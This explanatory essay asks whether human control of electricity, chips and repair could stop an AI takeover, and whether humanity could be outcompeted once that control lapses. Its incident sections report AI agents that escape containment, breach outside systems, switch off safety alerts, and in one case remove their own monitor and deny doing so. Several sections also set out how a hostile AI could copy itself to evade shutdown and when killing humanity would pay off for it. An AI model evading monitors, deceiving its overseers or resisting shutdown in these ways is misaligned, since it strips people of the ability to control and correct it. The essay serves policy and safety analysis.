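# Can human control of compute stop an AI takeover, and could humanity be outcompeted once that control is lost?

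## What does AI need people for, and what is argued from it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machinery that people design, build, power and repair. Among people who worry about AI systems turning against their makers, some think this dependence on human work gives humanity a strong defence. Others think the defence is real but temporary, and that once it lapses AI could outcompete humanity, roughly as a factory outcompetes a workshop.

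Here, compute means the chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. The technological base is the wider set of mines, factories, power stations, networks and know-how that a society, or a population of AI systems, needs to keep going. Leverage is the ability to influence another party by withholding what it needs or by imposing costs on it. A misaligned AI is a system that acts as if it pursues goals its developers did not intend and people would reject. This definition refers only to behaviour because nothing below depends on what goes on inside the system.

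Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against people's wishes, whether or not people survive. Human extinction is a separate outcome with much greater physical requirements, because the AI systems would have to run the power stations themselves instead of making people run them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

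### The two arguments

The dependence argument is that AI runs on chips, which need electricity and eventually break, and that people supply the electricity and replace the chips. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore stop running soon afterwards, and people who are still alive can refuse to work for it or cut its power. On extinction, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, writes that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). A 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, seems to have reached a similar view. According to The Sociable's summary, an AI system could wipe out humanity only if it had that objective, could act robustly in the physical world and could survive without human maintainers.

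The outcompetition argument is that AI's current dependence on people will not last. Cotra expects that as soon as AI systems can handle every step of their own production, the companies that make AI, chips and chipmaking equipment will race to automate, because automated work is faster and cheaper. Once AI-run industry no longer needs human labour, people could not weaken it by refusing to work. It could then outgrow human industry and take the energy, land and materials people live on, by outbidding them or pushing them out, possibly without any single act of violence. Cotra calls the end point "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

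These two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Someone can believe that AI would stop running without people in 2026 but not in 2040. Much of the disagreement is about dates, on which informed people differ by decades. The rest is about whether people would use their leverage while they still had it.

"Losing the technological base" can also mean two different things. The first is that AI gains a base that no longer needs people. Humanity may still have its own farms and power stations, but it has lost its leverage, and a general strike would achieve nothing. The second is that people lose the use of their own base, because of war, sabotage or AI systems that control the factories and won't give them back. AI may then still badly need human labour, but people cannot feed themselves or organise resistance without its consent. At present there is only one base, and people and AI both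 depend on it, so an attack that blacked out the grid to hurt people would black out the data centres too.

### Electricity, and what happens when it stops

The longer AI could keep running without human work, the less it depends on people. Suppose everyone in the chain stopped work tonight, without sabotaging anything, and nobody replaced them.

Electricity would fail first. A modern training cluster places an enormous load on one regional grid. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's clusters of around 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), spread over several data-centre buildings. Nvidia's H100 GPU draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw about 70 megawatts, not counting servers, networks and cooling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta was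 training Llama 3, tens of thousands of GPUs pausing or starting together could instantly change a site's power consumption by tens of megawatts, which stretched the limits of the grid.

Many different utilities and grid operators own power generation, so no one holds a worldwide chokepoint over electricity, meaning an input that its user cannot get elsewhere. Power can still be a local chokepoint, because a data centre usually depends on one grid and the people who run it.

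The Straight Dope's *when the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, an older newspaper column, draws on the experience of someone who had spent many months in power-station control rooms. It reports that coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and that many would probably trip (shut themselves down) if the control room were empty. The column is not peer-reviewed, and plants with newer controls may do better. But a grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so it could fail before all its plants trip. It seems a fair guess that a grid without operators would last between a few hours and a few days. Restarting it would also take skilled workers, who would begin with black-start generators, which the National Academies explain can start without a connection to the grid.

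When a data centre loses grid power, batteries carry the load for the first moments. Batteries cannot be the only emergency supply, and long outages call for fuel-burning generators, according to *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer. Most operators use diesel, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). How long the diesel lasts varies by site. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an undated personal web page, gives a rough guide of 24 to 72 hours or more from tanks on the premises. Generators fed by a gas pipeline can run for as long as the pipeline does, but the pipeline needs its own workers.

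Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* says it is nearly impossible to refuel a 500-megawatt data centre's diesel generators during an outage. Enchanted Rock sells a rival kind of generator, so it has an incentive to say this, but the arithmetic supports the claim. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns some 40% of that into electricity. A 500-megawatt site would therefore burn about 125,000 litres an hour, and people would have to drive in about four road tankers of fuel every hour until the outage ended.

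The dependence argument sometimes overlooks that an AI system in charge of its own data centre could switch off most of the chips to make its fuel last longer. If a site holds 48 hours of fuel at full load and runs at 1% of that load, the fuel lasts 200 days, provided the generators keep working without fresh oil and filters. A site with its own hydroelectric or solar supply would have no fuel limit. So without people, AI as a whole industry would last hours or days, while a few small remnants might last for months.

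Communications would fail within a similar time. According to Practical Engineering (2022), most telecommunications facilities have backup batteries that last four to eight hours, and some critical sites have generators. Data centres that were still running might be cut off from one another and from any robots or factories elsewhere.

### Cooling and repair

If the power stays on, a data centre can get through an ordinary day with very little human help. Llama 3's training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, but Meta's staff had to intervene manually in a significant way only three times. Automation handled the rest. The software detects a fault, drops the faulty machine from the job and restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

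A broken server can be dropped from the job, but it stays broken until a technician repairs it, and the technician may need a part that only the manufacturer has. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

The best evidence of what staff do comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of Delta's error logs and focuses on errors that often persist until an engineer resets a GPU, reboots a server or replaces a part. One such recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. Delta also had eight system-wide outages, after which engineers had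 to restart the system. A tornado caused one, and the others came from file systems, networks and planned maintenance; none came from a GPU. Excluding maintenance, there were six outages, or about one every twenty weeks.

A reasonable first estimate is that a powered but unattended machine of this type would run for twenty weeks before something stopped all of it at once. An AI system with administrator's access could do some of the restarting remotely. It could not replace a burnt-out network switch without a person or robot in the building, and network switches and cables accounted for 35 of the interruptions to Llama 3's training.

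How long cooling would last without people is harder to estimate. Pumps and fans stop when the power does, and chips under full load then overheat and switch themselves off within minutes. If the power stays on, cooling lasts until pumps, chillers or filters fail for lack of servicing, which might take weeks to months, but that is only a guess. Heat affects chips well before they get hot enough to switch off. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because of midday heat. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of GPU failures in the older American supercomputer Titan, reports that GPUs in the top cage of its cabinets failed sooner than those in the bottom cage, where the cold air flowed in.

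The companies that own the data centres, together with their contractors and suppliers, control this link. There are many such firms, but only a handful run clusters big enough to train the leading models.

### How fast would an unrepaired fleet shrink?

The chips last much longer than anything around them, and Meta's records can be used to estimate how much longer. Of the 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training, 47 were planned and 419 were not. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster, repeats the figure of 419 and puts the number of chips at up to 16,384 H100s. Meta's breakdown mistakenly lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, when 148 out of 419 is 35%. The individual counts add up to 419, so they are the better basis for the estimate.

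The 419 unexpected interruptions, over 54 days and 16,384 chips, come to a yearly rate of 17% per chip. But that total includes software bugs, cable problems and maintenance, most of which destroyed no chip. Counting only faulty GPUs (148) and faults in the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them (72) gives 220 faults, or 9% per chip per year. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* also attributes an annual failure rate of 9% to a Meta study.

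Meta's newer numbers look better. On a recurring run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, that is about 10% per chip per year from all causes, compared with 17% for Llama 3. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 30% of these interruptions, or about 3% per chip per year, compared with 9% for Llama 3. The true GPU figure is somewhat higher, because some faults that Meta classified under devices on the server's internal PCIe connection were also in GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues credit engineering work on particular faults and quick isolation of malfunctioning chips.

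The same paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. That is nearly three times as often as its rate for 32,000 GPUs would suggest, so the improvement may not carry over to the largest systems. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at that size, which again works out to 17% a year. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), using eleven months of data from two other Meta clusters, found that the failure rate kept changing as workloads, software and health checks changed, so no single yearly figure is very reliable.

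If a fraction *r* of the chips dies each year and nobody replaces them, a fleet of *N* chips shrinks to *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* after *t* years. For Meta's 16,384 chips:

| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (newer Meta run, GPU and memory faults) | 15,900 | 15,000 | 14,100 | 12,100 | 23 years |
| 9% (Llama 3, GPU and memory faults) | 14,900 | 12,300 | 10,200 | 6,400 | 7 years |
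| 17% (Llama 3, every unexpected interruption) | 13,600 | 9,400 | 6,500 | 2,500 | under 4 years |

The bottom row is a deliberately pessimistic bound because it counts each interruption as a dead chip. Even the 9% is probably too high, since a logged fault stops the job but doesn't necessarily ruin the hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after faults, separates failures that clear when training restarts on the same machines from those that need a reset, a repair or a new part. Restarting fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Nobody knows which share would apply to Meta's fleet. Applying the two shares to the 9% leaves about 2.5% to 7% a year that a restart would not fix.

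Titan gives a longer check, because it ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* counts 4,220 GPUs with a serious first failure among 19,319, an average of between 3% and 4% a year. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) says these faults often led to a replacement. Some units served for less than the full period, so the rate per year of actual service was higher. The failures also came late. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the published survival curves for the best-cooled cage as showing over 95% of GPUs still working at three years and, depending on position, from just over 60% to above 90% at six. A constant yearly rate therefore probably overstates early failures and understates later ones. Titan's chips were also much older than an H100 and ran much cooler.

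AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at five to seven years, which fits these numbers reasonably well. Goedecke traced the popular claim of a much shorter life, "three years at the most", to a pseudonymous tweet quoting an anonymous architect at Google. As counterevidence, Goedecke cited Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server (Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020). Part of the confusion comes from mixing up how long a chip physically lasts with how long it is worth running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where power is scarce, an old chip can become uneconomical to run because a newer one earns far more from the same electricity. That would hardly matter to AI systems cut off from human industry, because they would have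 no newer chips to switch to.

As an unrepaired fleet of chips shrinks, it would probably lose the ability to train large new models long before it lost the ability to run old ones. In the usual way of training a large model, every chip must work in step, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that a 100,000-GPU cluster with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery would be training only 44% of the time. They then changed the software so that only the affected group of chips goes offline while the rest keep training, and useful time rose to 80%. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per copy, so some copies can fail without stopping the others.

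All of this assumes that the electricity stays on. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs running on backup diesel generators with 72 hours of fuel would lose only about a dozen chips before the fuel ran out, if GPU and memory faults occurred at the rate seen in Llama 3's training, about four a day.

### Replacement chips and the industry behind them

For AI systems that kept their power, replacing chips would become the main constraint after some years. A fleet of 100,000 chips that loses 9% a year needs 9,000 new ones annually to stay the same size. Warehouse stocks would help for a while, but after that people or machines would have to make the replacements.

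Cotra lists the steps in making and running chips: mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, constructing buildings to house the chips and building new power sources to run them. AI Impacts describes the supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created, with a few key players at each step, scattered across the world. These key players are the real chokepoints. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, operates the fabs (chip factories) that make most of the leading chip designs. Debating Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra points out that even Google, which designs its own AI chips, has TSMC make them, and that AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity. Sand is abundant,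 but quartz pure enough for chipmaking comes from a small number of specialised deposits.

Chip fabs would probably not run for long without people. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, supposes that most routine tasks inside fabs are already automated and that people are there because machines sometimes need fixing. If so, an empty fab would run until enough machines had broken down, which might take days. The shutdown would immediately stop AI systems from expanding, but it would threaten their survival only gradually, as the installed chips wore out over the following years.

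### What the workers know

Lee argues that the semiconductor industry depends on tacit knowledge, meaning the skill that experienced workers have and never write down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. If every employee of the industry vanished but the equipment and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. AI Impacts makes the same point about engineers who pass on their craft through apprenticeship, and adds that other organisations have found that craft difficult to copy.

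Cotra has two replies. The first is that automating fab work would be profitable, so companies will train AI systems on these tasks, and the systems will learn from the workers while they are still around. The second is that AI may become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. These replies have some force, because the difficulty organisations have in copying a fab shows that the knowledge is hard to write down, but is weaker evidence that a system trained on the factory floor could not learn it. Both replies are about the future, however. In 2026 thousands of specialists, most of them in a few places, still hold this knowledge, and it would become unavailable as soon as they stopped working.

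Nobody has a good count of the people in the whole chain. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Lee says the total stays high even where machines do nearly all of a job, because the last 1% of the work is spread over the whole planet. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra wants a detailed map of the AI production stack that shows how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. She would then track how many remain indispensable from year to year.

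## Could people stop a hostile AI by cutting off its compute?

The previous section covered a case where everyone who keeps AI running stops work at once. In a real emergency, a single developer, power company or government would more likely have to act alone, within hours, against particular machines. The table lists the options from smallest to largest. Its speeds are rough estimates, because nobody has used most of these options against an AI that was resisting.

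| Measure | Who can do it | How fast it works | What they must know first | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | Its developer | Minutes, if the switch works | Which model or training run is misbehaving | Lost work, and lost service if customers rely on the model |
| Cut power to a site | The site's operator, or a utility | Minutes if the backup generators stop too, otherwise days | Which building the AI is running in | Every other user of the building loses service |
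| Close many sites | A government | Hours with a plan, perhaps weeks without one | Where the sites are and which ones matter | Online services fail across a country |
| Halt chip supply | The few governments with chokepoints on their territory | Years | Who is buying the chips | Shortages for everyone who needs new chips |
| Act worldwide | A nuclear power, or many governments and network companies together | Minutes to days | That the danger is global and worse than the cure | Widespread loss of power or communications, possibly nuclear war |

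### Stopping one model or one building

Developers routinely stop models for ordinary reasons and lose little more than the interrupted work. But the off switch is usually software on the developer's own network, so an AI system that has broken into that network may be able to disable it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) gained some of the access this would require. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool.

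Cutting the power avoids that problem, because a chip without electricity can't run anything. But a utility controls only the grid connection. When it disconnects a data centre, the backup generators start, and they could keep a few of the chips running for months. So somebody has to go there and stop the generators, which takes either the operator's cooperation or police who can get past whoever is guarding the gate. (A hostile AI might have people working for it by then.)

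The damage from shutting down a data centre depends on what else it runs. A training cluster may serve only its owner, but an ordinary cloud data centre could be handling hospital records and card payments. Shutting down a large site all at once could also disturb the regional power grid.

### Why copying weakens a single shut-off

Shutting down a model or a data centre stops only the machines that people have identified. A finished model is a file, and any machine with the file and enough chips can run it. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to other servers it could reach. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that the developer may not control all the data centres that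 run its model.

Copying a model could be quick. If it has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, the file is one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that in about 13 minutes.

Suppose there are *n* copies at separate sites, and people have a probability *q* of finding and stopping each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of stopping them all is *q*^*n*. With *q* at 95%, that is 36% for 20 copies and 0.6% for 100. A single survivor could start copying itself again. The real chance of stopping them all could be higher, because whatever reveals one copy probably helps people find the rest, or lower, because the surviving copies could learn from the first shutdowns.

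Copies still need hardware to run on, however. Just holding a trillion-parameter model in memory would take about thirteen H100s, or two standard servers. Many companies own that much hardware, although they might notice unauthorized use. Training a more capable successor is much harder to hide, because only a handful of firms run large enough clusters. Closing the largest sites could therefore stop a dispersed AI from training large new models, even if old copies kept running elsewhere.

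It is less clear whether today's models could copy themselves without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluates the skills they would need, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. Scores have risen steeply since 2023. But the tests use simplified, controlled settings, and AISI cautions that a good score doesn't show that a model could complete the whole process under real conditions.

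People can also copy a model to computers its developer doesn't control. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally capable rival with open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it. This removed the leverage governments had in the first turn. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security around model weights. This seems right, since a developer can switch off only the copies it controls, and ordering it to do so achieves very little once thousands of strangers have the file.

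### Closing sites across a country

A government could try to stop many copies of a hostile AI at once by closing every large data centre on its territory. It would need to know where they all are and have the legal power to close them, and it couldn't close sites abroad without other governments' help.

In September 2026, US politicians were still arguing about the legal power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Stan reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed down or shut down. Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would let the companies control the switch, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials on September 18 to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check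 regularly that it works.

A government could also stop the supply of new chips, but this is far too slow for an emergency because the chips already installed would last for years. An embargo makes more sense as a long-term limit on how far an AI population can grow.

### Three worldwide options

If copies of a hostile AI were running in dozens of countries, people might need a countermeasure that works globally. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened imminent catastrophe. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and nontechnical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI. The paper also excludes military strikes on power plants and computing sites because they would be hard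 to carry out worldwide.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating a nuclear warhead in space. The pulse induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. But buildings block much of the field. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce it tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded.

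A pulse attack would also take many warheads, because each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. This would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that people who know which sites to hit would do better to cut the power to a cluster or a region.

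The pulse might also do more harm to people than to the AI. Vermeer thinks it could disrupt power lines even where it did not damage the computers. That would cut off the AI's grid electricity, but data centres have backup generators and most homes do not.

Shutting down the internet wouldn't destroy any of the machines an AI runs on, but it might stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

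- The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routing information that tells traffic where to go. Washington would need control of nearly all the largest providers at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the domain name system's root servers could shut them down. This system turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this is more feasible, and most lookups would fail after about a day. But the system mainly exists for human convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
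- Workers could physically disconnect the network. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find another route.

Vermeer finds that a complete shutdown is unlikely and that even a successful one would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

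Specialised AI programs could do some of the deleting. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread through computers and use up the capacity the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer AI", which would look for copies and remove them. Vermeer rates these as relatively more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but they are highly speculative and might get out of control. A hunter with enough restrictions to be safe might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI. But people could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to take capacity from machines it had broken into. This is one of the few places in the paper where control of compute clearly favours people.

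Vermeer suggests combining the options, with the pulse as a last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so governments should plan coordinated local and national responses before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one.

I would not apply this pessimism to every hostile AI.

Vermeer supposes that an AI this dangerous might already be able to survive without human maintainers, which no AI system in 2026 can do. If the AI still needed them, people could also refuse to maintain it and wait for it to fail, but in the meantime they would have to live without the power stations that both they and the AI rely on.

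### Knowing whom to switch off

People have to work out what is attacking them before they can shut down the right machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that gave this problem to people who might face it. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

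In the first turn, participants learned of a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and they did not communicate.

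The response participants wanted depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Mobilising against China and cooperating closely with it in the same week would be very difficult, so a wrong initial guess could rule out the response that was needed.

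Participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But Smith and colleagues report that participants didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, and thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down the kinds of machines under attack. Many thought that if a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network needed to coordinate a response.

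This is evidence about what informed people would want in a crisis, but it is little evidence of how well a shut-off would work, because the designers had decided in advance that the agents would spread everywhere. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials were in a single run. The finding on attribution is still fairly convincing, because the question came up in all four runs and would arise even with a much less capable AI.

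### Detection and the switch in 2026

Attributing an AI attack proved difficult in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but between July 11 and 13 the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent had carried out the attack but not which model.

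Hugging Face could defend its own systems without that knowledge, but it could not stop the agents at their source because they were running on OpenAI's compute. The agents kept breaking into OpenAI's internal systems until July 19. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on July 19 set off an investigation, and the company began stopping the test runs the same day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed this publicly on July 21. It also quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible.

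OpenAI began to stop the runs within a day of understanding that it had a serious problem, but most of the delay came before that. In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, 22 days before OpenAI began to stop the runs, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios reports that staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5 the company opened a security incident, but the leaders of that response didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating with one another, and testing resumed. One person with all the reports and the authority to act on them might have helped more than additional monitoring tools.

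The delay was longer in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records. Whether the delay came from noticing the intrusion or from reporting it, the Australian government could not have asked for a shutdown in the meantime, because it didn't know about the intrusion.

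On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet from an environment that should have prevented it. Stan reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Over nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after detection. This agent was only sending questions to an outside chatbot, but in two and a half hours, an agent with a fast enough connection and access to a file like the terabyte one in the earlier example could copy it eleven times.

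OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI would resume work once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, but would not resume training the model involved. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

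In two further incidents, an OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team on October 3, and another agent removed its own monitor on October 6 and told the programmer that it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the incidents affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or have a tendency to evade monitoring. Either way, an agent that removes its monitor could also deprive staff of a warning like the 12-minute one they had in September.

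Both October agents were doing coding jobs inside OpenAI less than two weeks after it announced the pause. Either the pause did not cover that work or OpenAI had already lifted part of it.

None of this shows how a hostile AI would behave. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would have more reason to hide and to interfere with the switch, so under the same safeguards it would probably cause longer delays than those of 2026. However, OpenAI ran the July tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, and it has tightened them since.

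### Would people use a switch that worked?

Suppose that shutting AI down costs society *C*, that leaving a hostile AI running would cost *D*, and that the shutdown would succeed with probability *s*. If *p* is the probability that the AI really is hostile, the shutdown is worth its cost when *p* × *s* × *D* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *D*).

If a shutdown does 1% as much harm as the disaster and is certain to work, a 1% chance that the AI is hostile is enough to justify it. If the AI has copied itself so widely that a shutdown has only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold rises to 10%. If society also relies on AI so heavily that a shutdown does 5% as much harm as the disaster, the threshold is 50%. Early in an attack, when nobody is sure who is responsible, few leaders would be that confident.

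On June 27, staff did not step in, even though doing so would only have delayed an evaluation. Cutting off compute would do far more harm in a country whose hospitals, banks and power grid had come to depend on AI, because patients could die and wages could go unpaid within days. If the staff who once did the work had moved on, some of these systems would have no manual alternative. Vermeer makes a similar point about the internet, which people now need for industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control.

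Politics makes hesitation more likely. Everyone would see the harm from a shutdown and know who ordered it, but if it prevented a catastrophe, nobody could prove that the catastrophe had been coming. In RAND's European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of the problematic model, so acting against the company meant admitting the state's own failure. OpenAI's pauses are only weak evidence that people would accept these consequences, because the pauses mainly affected the company's own development work.

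A country might also need AI to defend itself. Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI. If they are right, a government that switched off every AI system in its territory would lose its defences against any copies of the hostile AI running abroad.

Preparation could make a shutdown less harmful. Participants in the exercise wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and the ability to shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them. Some wanted physical switches built into the machines, because a software switch might not work on a machine that an AI had already compromised. But participants in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. If every networked product had a shutdown switch, a hostile AI or an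 abusive government might find a way to use it too.

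## Would an AI that destroyed human society survive?

An AI system that killed most or all of humanity would remove the threat of people ordering a shutdown, but it would also lose the people who run the power stations and make the chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead in the same second. In a post replying to him, AI Impacts asks what the AI would gain by destroying human society. It points out that both sides can lose a war, and that in a society like today's the AI would probably lose this one too.

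### The argument in steps

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI has goals that reach far into the future, so it needs to keep running.
2. It runs on electricity and on chips that eventually wear out.
3. People run the power stations and make the replacement chips, and many of their skills exist only in their heads.
4. The AI could be confident of doing this work itself only if it had already done it.
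5. It has not done it.
6. Therefore, if it killed everyone now, it would be gambling all its goals on untested skills.

The claim that killing everyone would be a gamble for an AI is weaker than the claim that it would be suicide. An AI could survive the gamble, and might take it if its other options were bad enough.

The argument is also weak against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI attacks only after building microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. Those machines would give the AI its own industrial base before it attacked. Nobody has built such machines, and people disagree about whether an AI could design them without years of laboratory work.

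### Four objections

AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but replies that the AI couldn't be sure without trying, and that even a robot with hands as good as ours would have to learn each job. Most people, for example, can't etch a silicon wafer even though they have good hands.

Suppose rebuilding takes 100 separate skills, and the AI has a 99% chance of getting each one right first time. Its chance of getting all of them right is then 0.99^100, or 37%, which is a poor bet for an AI with a lot to lose. But it wouldn't need to succeed first time. If it could make ten attempts at each skill, each with only a 50% chance of working, it would have a 91% chance of mastering all 100. Real failures would not be independent, since one dead power supply could ruin every attempt at once. Still, the AI's prospects depend more on how many attempts it can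 make before its chips, power or robots fail than on how confident it is beforehand.

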